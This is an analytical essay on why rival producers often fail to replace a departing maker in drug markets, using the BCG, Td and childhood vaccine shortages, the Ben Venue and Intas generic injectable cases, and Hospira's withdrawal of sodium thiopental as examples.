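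With these substitutes, some patients can still be treated when BCG is unavailable, though the alternatives may work less well. In a survey of 100 American urologists, 57% said the shortage had kept them from treating patients in the previous 12 months. ImmunityBio, which wants to sell BCG in the United States, cited the survey in Fierce Pharma's *Amid Merck supply squeeze, ImmunityBio and Serum Institute snag FDA blessing*.

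The shortage continues. As late as June 2025, Merck told patients that the new plant would open by late 2026. In September 2026, it said that mechanical problems would delay the opening substantially and that it would announce a new date in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it is dividing its output among wholesalers according to their past purchases or contracts.

A Japanese strain of BCG may provide a second source. In a trial of about 1,000 patients, the Tokyo strain kept high-grade cancer from returning at least as well as Merck's. An estimated 64% of patients given the Tokyo strain and 58% of those given Merck's were alive without such a recurrence after five years, a difference that could be due to chance. In May 2026 ImmunityBio announced that it had exclusive rights to sell the Tokyo strain in the United States (ImmunityBio, 2026), but the FDA has not yet approved it. Some patients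 can get a different, genetically modified BCG, made by the Serum Institute of India, through an FDA programme for unapproved treatments. Demand for BCG may also rise, because in October 2026 the FDA widened the approved use of Anktiva, an ImmunityBio drug that doctors give together with BCG (FDA, 2026).

### Why the remaining maker cannot expand quickly

A vaccine maker that wants to replace a departed rival's doses first has to grow more bacteria or virus. Most drugs are made by chemical synthesis, but most vaccines come from living organisms, whose growth a maker can't speed up much. A Td maker told GAO that producing the purified vaccine takes seven to eight months, followed by eight to ten weeks of testing and four to six weeks of filling, packaging and final approvals. If Aventis started extra batches on the day Wyeth announced its exit, the first would have been ready in December 2001.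 Production time therefore accounts for most of the 17 months until supply recovered.

Making extra batches also requires spare plant capacity. Some vaccine plants can make only one product, and GAO found that Aventis's fixed capacity and the long production time kept it from filling the gap. Even a firm with spare capacity can lose months at the testing stage, as Lederle did in 1984. Because a bad lot can't be detected until near the end of production, a failure wastes all the time already spent growing and purifying it.

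Regulators inspect the plant as well as the product, and they can stop production that is already running. In October 1999 the FDA began stricter inspections of vaccine makers, with larger teams and more attention to record-keeping and quality control. Several makers told GAO that compliance had become harder. *Childhood Vaccine Shortages* (Orenstein, 2002), testimony by the head of CDC's immunisation programme, reported that as of June 2002 three of the four major makers of childhood vaccines had recently had trouble producing enough of at least one product. The rivals that might have replaced Wyeth's doses were thus struggling with the same rules. When one regulator supervises a whole industry, the event that pushes one producer out may also slow the others.

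A new supplier must wait much longer. It has to run clinical trials in three phases, then apply for a licence that covers the vaccine's safety and effectiveness as well as the plant's manufacturing process. Makers that already sell a vaccine abroad also need this licence. The FDA accepts foreign trials but usually asks for more data, such as evidence that Americans respond to the vaccine in the same way.

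| Step | Documented lead time |
|---|---|
| One batch of BCG | More than 3 months, including 30 days of bacterial growth |
| One batch of Td | About 11 months |
| Getting an existing vaccine to market without its preservative | About 10 months (a hepatitis B vaccine) to 2 years (a DTaP vaccine) |
| FDA review of a new vaccine | Median 18.5 months |
| Clinical trials and FDA review together | Usually more than 5 years |
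| Merck's new BCG plant, with approvals | 5 to 6 years planned, now longer |
| Tokyo-strain BCG trial, first patient to results | 9 years |

The FDA can speed up its review of some applications. It reviewed a new pneumococcal vaccine in about 8.5 months because no other vaccine against the disease protected children under two. In 2002, a new brand of an existing vaccine did not normally qualify for faster review. The FDA reasoned that a shortage would end before even a fast review could finish, so no unmet need would remain. This was true of the Td shortage, but the rule also slowed the arrival of additional makers in normal times, which made the next shortage more likely. GAO recommended that the FDA consider using the faster procedures even when there was no shortage.

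In 2002 the law required the sole maker of a life-saving drug to give six months' notice before stopping production, but it did not cover vaccines. The four large vaccine makers told GAO that they wouldn't object to a similar rule. Such notice would have helped only a little, because six months is just over half the time it takes to make Td.

A stockpile built in advance can cover the gap. If the 40% fall in Td lasted for all 19 months, the country lost about seven and a half months of normal supply, so a six-month reserve would have covered most of the loss. Since 1993 the law had required CDC to buy a six-month reserve of childhood vaccines, but by 2002 the agency had partial reserves of only two, for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR).

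The only maker of MMR vaccine closed part of its plant in August 2001, after an FDA inspection, and deliveries fell by about 45%. The company released nearly a million doses from the MMR reserve, but about two million stayed there because part of the reserve still needed processing in the closed plant and new quality checks limited how much the company could release. Building reserves also takes spare capacity, which these makers lacked. CDC estimated that stocking reserves of every recommended childhood vaccine would take four to five years and $705 million.

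### Why so few makers remain

In 1967 the United States had 26 licensed vaccine manufacturers. By 2002 it had 12, and four of them made almost all the routine childhood vaccines. Five of the eight vaccines on the childhood schedule had a single major maker. Proposed explanations for this decline include lawsuits, low government prices and the high fixed cost of production.

Fear of lawsuits could explain why manufacturers left. Nearly every healthy child receives these vaccines. Some fall ill soon afterwards by chance, and a few because of the vaccine, and a court can't always tell which. At a dollar a dose, a single million-dollar award would use up the revenue from a million doses. In 1984, Wyeth kept making DTP but let Lederle sell it, which makes sense if Wyeth was worried about lawsuits rather than production costs.

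Congress responded in 1986 with the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, partly to stop makers from leaving. The program pays people injured by childhood vaccines from a trust fund, which reduces what makers owe in court. The evidence that it worked is mostly timing. In 2002 the health department told GAO that children had had steady access to vaccines for more than 15 years, a period that began around the time the law passed. The number of major companies supplying a childhood whooping cough vaccine fell to one in December 1984 and had risen to four by 2000.

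But Connaught returned to the market in April 1985, before the 1986 law, so it was evidently willing to bear the risk of lawsuits on some terms, perhaps at a higher price. DTaP was also a newer product, which may have attracted makers regardless of the law. The total number of licensed makers improved less, though the counts for 1967 and 2002 do not show how much of the fall came before 1986.

Liability does not explain the later exits. A working group of the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which advises the health department, acknowledged that the shortages of 2000–02 did not appear to be related to lawsuits. It still recommended strengthening the compensation scheme to encourage companies to enter the business or stay in it. Makers were facing new class actions over thimerosal, and the plaintiffs argued that the scheme did not cover their claims. Sanofi stopped making BCG because of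 contamination, and the scheme, which is for childhood vaccines, does not cover BCG as a cancer treatment for adults.

One argument is that the CDC buys so much vaccine that it can hold prices too low for makers to stay in the market. CDC contracts covered about half of all childhood vaccine doses in 2002. At contract prices, a full course cost $413, more than half of it for the two newest vaccines, against chickenpox and pneumococcal disease. Those two account for about five of the roughly 23 doses, so they cost at least $40 a dose on average, while the older vaccines averaged about $11 or less.

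The two expensive vaccines had one maker each, while cheaper, older vaccines against hepatitis B and Hib, a cause of meningitis, had two and three respectively. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low prices drove makers away. It is weak evidence, though, because a new vaccine often starts with one maker and may attract others later. Low prices could still discourage a company from renovating an old plant, and they are a leading explanation for lasting shortages of generic injectable drugs. But Wyeth did not give price as its reason.

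Wyeth's explanation to GAO fits the fixed-cost account best. The company had already planned to drop DTaP within a few years because it did not expect to compete with new combination vaccines, which protect against more diseases per injection. It then had trouble removing thimerosal, and a federal agreement required it to make major upgrades to the buildings where it produced tetanus toxoid. If it had stayed, it would have needed several years before it could sell vaccine that met the FDA's requirements. Pink Sheet's *Tetanus/Diphtheria Vaccine In Shortage* reports that, under a 3 October consent decree with the government, Wyeth would owe 18.5% of future net sales from another plant, in Marietta, if that plant missed its deadlines.

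Fixed costs, such as keeping a plant up to standard, hurt the smaller firm most. About four million babies are born in the United States each year, and each should have five doses of DTaP, so the market is about 20 million doses a year, and lower prices would not expand it. If keeping a plant up to standard costs $20 million a year, a company with three quarters of the market pays $1.33 a dose and one with a quarter pays $4. If the larger firm also brings out a combination vaccine that doctors prefer, the smaller one loses volume and its cost per dose rises further. The committee that sets the vaccination schedule encourages this switch by preferring combination vaccines where possible, so that children need fewer injections.

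The same problem discourages new firms from replacing those that leave. A newcomer would have to spend years running trials and building a plant, then share a market limited by the number of births with a company that has already paid for both. Some firms were still trying in 2002, when GAO counted 11 routine vaccines in development, about half of them new brands of existing products. The advisory committee's working group gave little support to government-owned factories. These would face the same long production times, and competition from a subsidised plant might lead the remaining private makers to leave.

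## Generic injectable drugs: plant closures and lasting shortages

When a large plant that makes generic sterile injectables stops production, hospitals can go short for years. These drugs are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, given by needle or drip, such as saline, morphine, antibiotics and the older cancer drugs. Shortages can last this long even though most of these drugs don't have to be grown from living organisms, which should make them easier to replace than vaccines. The average generic injectable also has five makers in the United States, according to Holtkamp and Murphy (2024), in *An Examination of the Return on Investment of Generic Injectable Prescription Drugs*.

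### How hospitals get their injectables

Injections bypass the digestive system, which destroys most germs, so makers fill and seal the vials in special sterile plants. One production line may handle 20 to 30 products a year, and workers must clean it each time they switch, which can itself let in microbes or particles. Many lines run day and night, so an extra batch of one drug postpones another. Companies also tend to reserve each line for drugs with similar chemistry and packaging. This account of the industry comes from Wosińska and Frank (2023), *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*. A plant closure can therefore affect dozens of drugs at once, and a rival with full lines can replace one of them only by making less of something else.

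Almost all American hospitals buy through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for them. The three largest, Vizient, Premier and HealthTrust, represent more than 80% of hospital beds. Their contracts usually last one to three years and fix the maker's price, but seldom require hospitals to buy a set amount. Hospitals can switch to a better offer, and pharmacists told Wosińska and Frank that they would do so to save as little as $5,000. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, pays hospitals a lump sum for each stay, so a hospital keeps whatever it saves on drugs.

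### Ben Venue, 2011–13

Ben Venue Laboratories, a German-owned company in Bedford, Ohio, made injectables for its sister firm, Bedford Laboratories, and under contract for many others. It slowed production in 2011 because of quality problems. The next year the House Oversight Committee accused the FDA of causing shortages, saying that the agency's enforcement had shut down 30% of the capacity of four of the largest makers (*Oversight Report*, 2012). The FDA replied that the companies, including Ben Venue, had themselves decided to stop, and that it had offered to help them avoid it, according to RAPS (2012).

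In January 2013 Ben Venue signed a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to improve quality. In October it announced that it would close by the end of the year, with the loss of 1,100 jobs (Wright 2013, *Boehringer explores strategic options to continue product supply*). The owners had already spent about $350 million on the plant. They expected to lose another $700 million over five years before it met the FDA's standards, industry sources told The Cancer Letter (*Secretive Contract Manufacturing Arrangements Complicate Solutions to Shortages of Generics*).

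Nobody seems to have published Ben Venue's production volume, so the share that rivals replaced cannot be calculated, but the number of drugs in shortage gives some idea. Bedford's catalogue listed 66 injectables. Soon after the closure, 25 of them were in short supply, and the University of Utah's Drug Information Service, which tracks shortages, cited the closure as a reason for all 25. Rivals apparently covered most of the other 41.

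An average of 5.1 firms held a licence for each drug in shortage, close to the average of 5.4 for the whole catalogue. But the number of licences was a poor guide to the number of manufacturers, because some holders weren't making the drug and others may have hired Ben Venue to make it. A hospital that bought from two companies could have been relying on one factory without knowing it, since the FDA treats these manufacturing arrangements as trade secrets.

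A few drugs had no competing supplier. Bedford was the only approved American maker of the cancer drug thiotepa, and when its production faltered, the FDA allowed imports of an Italian company's version, according to Fox News' *Hospitals fight drug scarcity, fear patients harmed*. An industry scheme to speed recovery from shortages had stalled by July 2013 because there were too few manufacturers to make up the lost supply (Pink Sheet's *Generic Rx Shortage Initiative Stuck*).

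Erin Fox, who ran the Utah service, predicted that Ben Venue's exit would prolong shortages by four years or more. In 2014 the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), which publishes the Utah data, counted a record 320 drugs in shortage. The record stood until early 2024, when the count reached 323, according to ASHE's *FDA to allow import of oncology drug amid nationwide shortage*. Other plants had also stopped or slowed production in the same period, so Ben Venue accounts for only part of the 2014 peak.

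### Intas and cisplatin, 2022–24

Cisplatin and carboplatin are platinum-based chemotherapy drugs that doctors prescribe for up to a fifth of cancer patients. Intas, an Indian company that sells in the United States as Accord, entered both markets between 2015 and 2017. By 2022 it had 53% of American cisplatin sales and 22% of carboplatin sales, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Drug Shortages in the U.S. 2023* (2023), which uses national sales data. To replace Intas's cisplatin, the other makers would have had to more than double their output of the drug.

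On 22 November 2022 three FDA inspectors arrived at Intas's plant near Ahmedabad and found hundreds of bags of shredded documents in a garbage truck. They concluded that staff had been hiding quality problems, and Intas shut the plant down, as KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics* reported. Premier understood by December that cisplatin was at risk but did not immediately raise the alarm because it feared panic buying. The FDA announced a cisplatin shortage on 10 February 2023. A carboplatin shortage followed in April, presumably in part because doctors who couldn't get cisplatin were using carboplatin instead.

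Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer made more carboplatin from March, but not enough to end the shortage. The FDA allowed Qilu, a Chinese company whose cisplatin was not approved in the United States, to send four lots and later ten more, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies. The agency also worked with five makers to increase capacity and helped a sixth return to the market after it had stopped making an approved cisplatin product (Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA's Efforts Result in Cisplatin Supply Exceeding Demand* (2024)). In 2023 the FDA also let Intas, the producer that had left, resume shipping cisplatin, carboplatin and 14 other injectables (Fierce Pharma's *FDA commissioner heralds end to US shortfall of chemo drug cisplatin*), so some of the recovery came from its return.

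On 12 September 2023, ten months after the inspection, the White House said that cisplatin supply was close to its earlier level, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*1 cancer drug in shortage nearing 100% resupply, White House says*). The FDA did not declare the shortage over until 27 June 2024, and carboplatin stayed on its shortage list longer.

In a study paid for by the generic makers' trade association, the IQVIA Institute found that rivals had "largely" replaced the lost volume by mid-2023, but doctors were still reporting shortages. In a June 2023 survey of academic cancer centres, 93% lacked enough carboplatin and 70% were short of cisplatin. A practice in Virginia gave some patients 60% of the best carboplatin dose one week and 80% the next. Part of the explanation is that the IQVIA Institute counts sales. Hospitals order far more than usual once they hear of a shortage, so sales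 can recover while the drug sits in the largest buyers' storerooms and small clinics, which suffered most in this shortage, run short.

*Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths* (Raeke, 2024) describes the best evidence on patients, a study by Jacob Reibel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They used records of 11,797 adults with advanced cancers, for whom platinum drugs are the recommended first treatment, and compared those who started treatment in the year before the shortage with those who started during it. Platinum use fell by 2.7% over the year and by 15.1% in June 2023, the worst month. The team estimated that about 1,000 patients nationwide missed out on platinum drugs. After a median of 7.6 months, deaths did not differ between the two groups, probably because other effective drugs were available. The researchers chose advanced cancers because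 they expected the biggest effect there, as doctors were saving platinum drugs for curable patients. However, they counted anyone who began treatment with a platinum drug as treated, even at 60% of the usual dose.

Intas supplied about 35% of the combined volume of the two drugs. As a rough estimate, if use fell by 15% in the worst month, other sources had replaced a little over half of the lost supply by then and more than 90% over the whole year. Both figures probably overstate how much rivals replaced, because hospital stocks, smaller doses and Intas's own return also helped to fill the gap.

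Shortages do more harm when the alternatives are worse. In 2011 hospitals ran short of norepinephrine, which doctors use to raise blood pressure in septic shock, and more patients with that condition died. Wosińska and Frank cite an unpublished FDA analysis that estimated the cost of the extra deaths at $13.7 billion. They compare this with the roughly $365 million a year that American hospitals together spend on extra labour because of shortages. A hospital that pays more for a reliable supplier therefore bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to its patients.

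### Shortage statistics

Shortage counts vary by source. The FDA lists a drug only after confirming that total supply does not meet demand, while the Utah service, which compiles the pharmacists' society's list, also records smaller disruptions. In mid-2023 the FDA listed about 135 drugs and the society listed 309.

In *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity*, Stomberg (2018) studied 1,549 disruptions recorded in the Utah data from 2001 to mid-2013. The number of shortages in progress rose nearly fourfold between 2007 and 2013, and their average age almost doubled. The median resolved shortage of an injectable lasted five months, but the mean was 9.8 months because a few went on for years. Long shortages accumulate on the list while short ones drop off, so the average age of current shortages exaggerates how long a new one is likely to last.

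Stomberg found that pills had fewer shortages than injectables but followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two monthly series. This is hard to explain with any theory that depends on sterile production lines, or with a well-known theory about Medicare.

Before 2005, Medicare reimbursed doctors and clinics for injected drugs based on list prices, which were well above what they paid. It then switched to a formula based on average selling prices. Clinics lost much of their margin, and Medicare's payments were slow to catch up when a maker raised its price during a shortage. Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley (2012) built a model in which companies choose their capacity before they know what disruptions will come. Under the 2005 formula, they build less and shortages become more frequent. The researchers also found fewer shortages in their data where Medicare paid more.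 Stomberg accepts that this could explain why injectables run short more often than pills, but the 2005 formula did not apply to most pills, so it can't explain why shortages of both rose together.

Stomberg tested a different explanation, that the FDA became stricter. In a regression, ten extra inspections ending in citations in a month were associated with about 1.4 more new injectable shortages over that month and the next six, and a similar increase for pills. Each group averaged about five new shortages a month. The relationship is statistically significant, but the model explains only about a sixth of the variation in new shortages. It also doesn't show whether stricter inspectors caused the shortages, because worsening plants would also have produced more citations and more shortages.

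Manufacturers also moved production abroad in these years. Galdin (2024), in *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, reports that overseas plants grew from 15% of those making generics for the American market in the early 2000s to more than 80% by 2020. Companies keep secret which plant makes which drug, so Galdin matched drugs to plants by combining confidential FDA records with customs data for 2002–2019. Drugs whose production had moved to Asia were 56% more likely to face shortages than American-made ones, and their shortages lasted 130 days longer on average.

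This comparison could mislead if companies moved the drugs that were already in trouble. Galdin therefore matched each drug that moved with similar ones that stayed, and the difference fell to 13%. Galdin also used changes in disease rates in Asia to predict which drugs would move there for reasons unrelated to American shortages. This method gave an increase of 54% for drugs whose production moved completely. It assumes that Asian demand affects American supply only through plant location, but a plant with more Asian customers might have less to send to America, which would inflate the estimate. The 13% figure looks safer, though the matching may have missed some differences between drugs.

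### Why shortages don't attract new makers

In the Cournot model, the higher price after an exit draws in new supply. Hospitals need roughly the same amount of a cancer drug whatever it costs, so losing half the supply ought to raise the price enormously. It did on the grey market, where speculators resell hoarded drugs. A bottle of carboplatin that normally cost $30 sold there for $185 in early May 2023 and $345 a week later. The makers got little of this money because their contracts had fixed the price before the shortage began, and a maker still selling at $30 gets nothing from the grey-market price to help pay for a new production line.

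Lack of capacity is a second obstacle, although how much capacity exists is disputed. Anthony Sardella of Washington University in St Louis told KFF Health News that American generics plants were half idle. Wosińska and Frank acknowledge studies showing plenty of sterile capacity, but argue that little of it can help in a shortage. A company needs FDA permission to sell the drug, the plant needs approval to make it, and the idle line may suit only other kinds of product. Moving a broad range of injectables to another site takes a year or two. In 2011 government economists found that demand had grown while capacity stayed the same, so plants were running nearly full (FDA (2011)).

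The returns to entering are also poor. Holtkamp and Murphy, economists at the US health department, looked at 447 generic injectables launched between July 2018 and July 2021. On their middle estimate of costs, 70% had not made a profit after three years. As a group, the products returned 17%, but only because a few did extremely well, including six that each made more than $100 million. The return was 42% with the low cost estimate and zero with the high one. Generic pills earned 55%. The economists' range is so wide because they had no data on what companies spent and relied on published averages.

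By their middle estimate, a company spends about $9.2 million to develop a generic injectable and get it approved, then keeps 58 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. It must therefore sell nearly $16 million worth to recover its money, ignoring interest. Half of all generic drugs have total sales of less than $1 million a year, according to the Center for American Progress. In a market with $1 million in annual sales, a newcomer would need about 16 years to break even, even if it won every customer.

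The cisplatin market is bigger, but still small. American buyers bought about 58 million units in the 18 months to June 2023, at less than a dollar each, so sales came to under $40 million a year. A newcomer with a quarter of that market would keep at most $5.6 million a year and would need about 20 months to recover its costs. The shortage lasted less than 17 months, and the newcomer would have spent part of that time waiting for approval. A newcomer without a suitable plant would also have had to build one, which can cost $500 million or more.

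The old leader may be back by the time the newcomer is ready to sell. Intas had already paid for its plant and approvals. It was presumably one of the cheapest producers, because it had won more than half the cisplatin market within about seven years in an industry where buyers choose on price. Hospitals that had bought from the newcomer during the shortage could switch back, because their contracts don't guarantee purchases. They would also need less for a while as they used up their stockpiles. Wosińska and Frank report that makers expect this drop in sales and are therefore less willing to increase production. The most useful entrant in 2023 was the former cisplatin maker, which avoided much of the cost and delay because it already had an approved product.

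### Are low quality or low prices to blame?

GAO found in 2014 that shortages usually begin when a maker stops or slows production to fix a quality problem, as Ben Venue and Intas did. Woodcock and Wosinska, who were then FDA officials, traced such quality problems to economic incentives, so low prices may still be part of the cause.

They argue that a maker that spends more on maintenance can't charge more for its drug, because hospitals treat all approved copies as identical and can see the price but not how well a company maintains its plant. Companies cut costs until an inspector or a contaminated batch forces them to stop production, and the other makers don't have enough spare capacity to replace them. Stomberg adds that this competition favours the companies most willing to take risks, so the more careful firms may already have left the market when the FDA stops a risky one. The FDA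 sometimes relaxes its standards to avoid a shortage, which also teaches makers that they need not meet them.

If this is right, higher prices alone would not help much, because hospitals would still choose the cheapest supplier and the cheapest supplier would still cut corners. Galdin's results are consistent with this. She estimated that buyers respond strongly to price but hardly at all to a supplier's record of shortages. In her simulations, letting prices rise during a shortage increased the number of patients who got their drugs by 2–5%, while making suppliers pay penalties for failing to deliver increased it by 30–48%. A subsidy for moving production back to the United States raised prices by about 30% and benefited consumers by only 1–2%. These results depend on her estimates of how companies would respond to rules that nobody has tried on this scale.

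Civica Rx, a nonprofit that hospitals set up to prevent shortages, is a small real-world test of whether hospitals will buy a more reliable supply. It signs five-year contracts at fixed prices and quantities and keeps six months of stock. Its members have a third of American hospital beds, but it accounts for less than 10% of generic injectable sales, so hospitals that could buy a more reliable supply mostly don't.

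Still, low prices contribute to shortages. Ben Venue's owners were willing to spend $350 million on quality but gave up on the plant because they did not expect it to be profitable. Shortages are also more common among cheap drugs. In early 2023, 11% of drugs that cost less than a dollar a unit were on the shortage list, compared with about 1% of those that cost more than $500. Cheap drugs also tend to be old and to have many makers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price.

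The IQVIA Institute found 228 drugs that had lost at least one version since the end of 2017, and argues that companies often drop unprofitable drugs without causing shortages. This is true partly by definition, because its analysts classified any drug with both a discontinuation and a shortage as a shortage and left it out of the 228. The more useful finding is that nearly two thirds of the discontinued versions had less than a tenth of their market. Small exits like these are easy to absorb, but Viatris had 44% of the market for the leukaemia drug cytarabine when it stopped making it in 2021. Two other makers were left to fill the gap, and the shortage was still going on in mid-2023.

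The platinum drugs are now in shortage again. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 cancer drugs in shortage* (July 2026) reported that hospitals buying through Premier were receiving only about two thirds of the cisplatin they ordered. Apotex, which had distributed Qilu's cisplatin in 2023, stopped selling carboplatin early in 2026. Accord dropped two sizes of carboplatin vial and could not say when the others would be available, and Pfizer did not expect some of its vials until March 2027. Reuters' *Indian cancer patients battle shortage of key drugs as platinum costs surge* (2026) linked a shortage of the same drugs in India to the price of platinum. If that is also why American supply fell, low prices are a direct cause of the shortage, because makers cannot pass on a higher cost until their contracts end.

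AJMC's *Drug Shortages Force More Toxic Treatment Swaps in Lung Cancer* (2026) reported in December that doctors have again had to switch lung cancer patients to more toxic treatments. In Greenwood's *Why There's a Shortage of Chemotherapy Drugs* (2026), Matthew Christian of US Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets standards for medicines, says that 95% of shortages across all kinds of drugs at the end of 2025 had carried over from 2024. He adds that current shortages have lasted more than five years on average, compared with about two in 2019. The average has risen partly because short disruptions have dropped off the list, but also because the oldest shortages have not brought in enough new supply to end them, even after years.

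## Hospira's withdrawal of sodium thiopental in 2011

Hospira, an Illinois drug company, stopped making the anaesthetic sodium thiopental in 2011 because it could not promise that American prisons would not use it to execute people. No American company has taken over production, but surgeons already had other anaesthetics and prisons found other drugs. The replacement share therefore ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on whether we count thiopental, anaesthesia or executions.

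### How the drug disappeared

Most states that executed prisoners by injection gave thiopental first, to make the prisoner unconscious, then a muscle relaxant and a drug that stops the heart. Hospira was the only American maker of thiopental, and 34 of the 35 states that used lethal injection relied on it, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

Hospira had stopped production well before it announced its exit. In the summer of 2009 it lost its source of the active ingredient. Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* explained that the supplier, which FDA records identify as Abbott Laboratories, had stopped making it. Hospira planned to resume production in early 2011 at its factory in Liscate, near Milan. CHEManager's *Hospira To Stop Making Sodium Thiopental* (2011) reported that the Italian parliament would allow this only if the company guaranteed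 that nobody would use the drug in capital punishment.

Hospira discussed the demand with Italian officials and its wholesalers and decided that it could not give the guarantee. It also said that the Italian plant was the only viable place to make the drug, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011). Hospira left the market on 21 January 2011. In a press release quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011), it blamed the Italian requirements and the difficulty of bringing the drug back.

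Production therefore ended more because of Italy's objection than Hospira's. Hospira said it had never condoned the use of its drug in executions, but it had been ready to resume production even though it knew prisons were buying some of the drug. If its old supplier had continued, American hospitals and prisons might have had thiopental for years longer.

Hospira's exit turned a halt of about 18 months into a permanent one. American output was zero in both December 2010 and February 2011, so comparing output just before and after the announcement would show no effect. The loss is the production Hospira had planned for 2011 and later.

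### Why nobody replaced it

Hospira was the only maker, so no rival had a licence and a working production line to expand. A new producer would have had to recover the approval and plant costs of a generic injectable from sales of an old drug that hospitals were using less each year.

Other potential makers had the same reason to stay away. In the Cournot model, an entrant's costs do not depend on why the leader left, but a company that took over thiopental would also have faced the controversy over its use in executions. A European plant would probably have faced the same demand for a guarantee, and an American one would have become known as the country's supplier of execution drugs, in return for modest sales.

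Some states replaced thiopental with pentobarbital, a related sedative, which put its Danish maker, Lundbeck, in Hospira's position. Oklahoma had already used pentobarbital in an execution in December 2010, and within days of Hospira's exit Ohio announced that it would switch, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that collects data on capital punishment. In July 2011 Lundbeck changed its distribution so that prisons in states with the death penalty could no longer order the drug. That December the European Union began to require a permit for exports of both thiopental and pentobarbital, to keep them out of executions.

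This resembles Glover's spirals, in which one refusal leads to another, though Hospira's example probably wasn't what led Lundbeck to refuse. Campaigners turned to Lundbeck because prisons had switched to its drug.

Lundbeck gave up one group of customers and kept supplying hospitals, but Hospira stopped selling thiopental to hospitals too, in order to keep it out of executions. Executions used a tiny part of the supply, since the country had 46 of them in 2010. Hospira could perhaps have tried Lundbeck's approach, but Italy wanted it to control the drug all the way to the final user. Hospira told the AP, in a story carried by the Press Herald, that it could not stop wholesalers' stock from reaching prisons and did not want to risk being held liable.

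Imports also failed to replace Hospira's thiopental. Several states bought the drug from an overseas pharmacy that operated out of the back room of an unrelated business, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren. Arizona found a foreign source and Nebraska found one in India, according to Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit*. The FDA had approved none of this thiopental, but it let shipments through. Death row prisoners sued, and in 2012 a federal judge ruled that the agency had to keep unapproved thiopental out. An appeals court upheld the main part of the ruling in 2013. The FDA later blocked a shipment to Texas, according to Death Penalty News (2016), a blog that collects press reports. Unapproved imports helped end the cisplatin shortage in 2023, but the courts had barred them for execution drugs.

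### Anaesthesia without thiopental

Hospira's hospital customers lost a drug that doctors had used for decades. In a statement that Death Penalty News (2011) reposted, the American Society of Anesthesiologists said it was "extremely troubled" and that thiopental would no longer be available to patients in the United States or any other country. The statement was right about American patients but overstated the loss elsewhere, since Nebraska had just bought some thiopental from India.

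Most operations went ahead with other anaesthetics. Propofol and other newer drugs had largely overtaken thiopental before the exit, according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*, and doctors moved further away from it while Hospira was not producing, so the switch was mostly complete by January 2011. The American Society of Anesthesiologists still called thiopental a first-line choice in many cases, and some doctors and pharmacists said they needed it for particular groups of patients. Those patients had to make do with a second choice, a loss that the number of operations does not reflect.

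So the replacement share for anaesthesia was probably close to 100%, although nobody seems to have published national figures on thiopental use to confirm it. Hospitals now depended more on propofol, which prisons could also turn to. In October 2013 Missouri's governor called off what would have been the first execution with propofol, because the European Union might have responded by restricting exports of a drug that American surgeons use every day. The same threat that removed thiopental could have done far more harm with propofol, but this time it stopped a state from using the drug, and production continued.

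### Did the shortage reduce executions?

The shortage led several states to put executions on hold in 2010 as their stocks ran out. The best data on its longer-run effect are the annual execution totals in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026).

Executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, so the fall after 2010 cannot all be due to thiopental. The table compares the actual numbers with two rough projections from 2009, the year Hospira's production stopped. One continues the average decline since 1999, about 6% a year. The other continues the slower decline since 2001, about 3% a year, because 1999 was a peak and starting from a peak exaggerates the trend.

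| Year | Executions | If the 1999–2009 decline had continued | If the 2001–2009 decline had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 49 | 50 |
| 2011 | 43 | 46 | 49 |
| 2012 | 43 | 43 | 48 |
| 2013 | 39 | 40 | 46 |
| 2014 | 35 | 38 | 45 |
| 2015 | 28 | 36 | 43 |
| 2016 | 20 | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 254 | 285 | 324 |

Over the seven years there were 11–22% fewer executions than projected. That probably overstates the effect of the drug shortage, because the gap includes everything else that changed after 2009. The 2009 total was also unusually high, since a Supreme Court case had delayed many executions in 2007 and 2008. The timing also doesn't fit a simple shortage. In 2011, the year Hospira withdrew thiopental, there were only three fewer executions than in 2010, and on the steeper projection two thirds of the gap comes from 2015 and 2016.

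Prisons replaced thiopental quickly because they needed so little. Texas uses about five grams of pentobarbital per execution, so 46 executions would take about 230 grams, which a single pharmacy can make. The state's stock from before Lundbeck's restrictions lasted until September 2013, when it used expired pentobarbital to execute a prisoner. It got more in time for an execution two weeks later from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes drugs to order, according to The Verge's *Killshot can doctors and drug makers do no harm from death row* (2013). Compounding pharmacies have less FDA oversight than drug makers and don't need the approvals that keep newcomers out of the market for generic injectables.

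This supply was fragile because it depended on secrecy. When the Associated Press identified Texas's supplier in 2013, the pharmacy withdrew and demanded its vials back. Many other pharmacies refuse to supply prisons at all. The strongest evidence that the shortage mattered comes from states that never overcame it. Ohio's governor has postponed every execution since taking office in 2019 and has blamed drug companies' unwillingness to supply prisons. The shortage also slowed executions nationally, according to an April 2016 analysis listed in The Marshall Project's *Lethal Drugs*.

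Texas is a counterexample. It had been buying execution drugs from compounding pharmacies since 2013, but in 2016 it executed only seven people, its fewest in 20 years, which the Pew Research Center (2016) gave as one reason for the national decline in executions. Just five states carried out executions that year, compared with 20 in 1999. They may have been the five that had secured drugs, or the five whose officials still wanted executions enough to look for drugs, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

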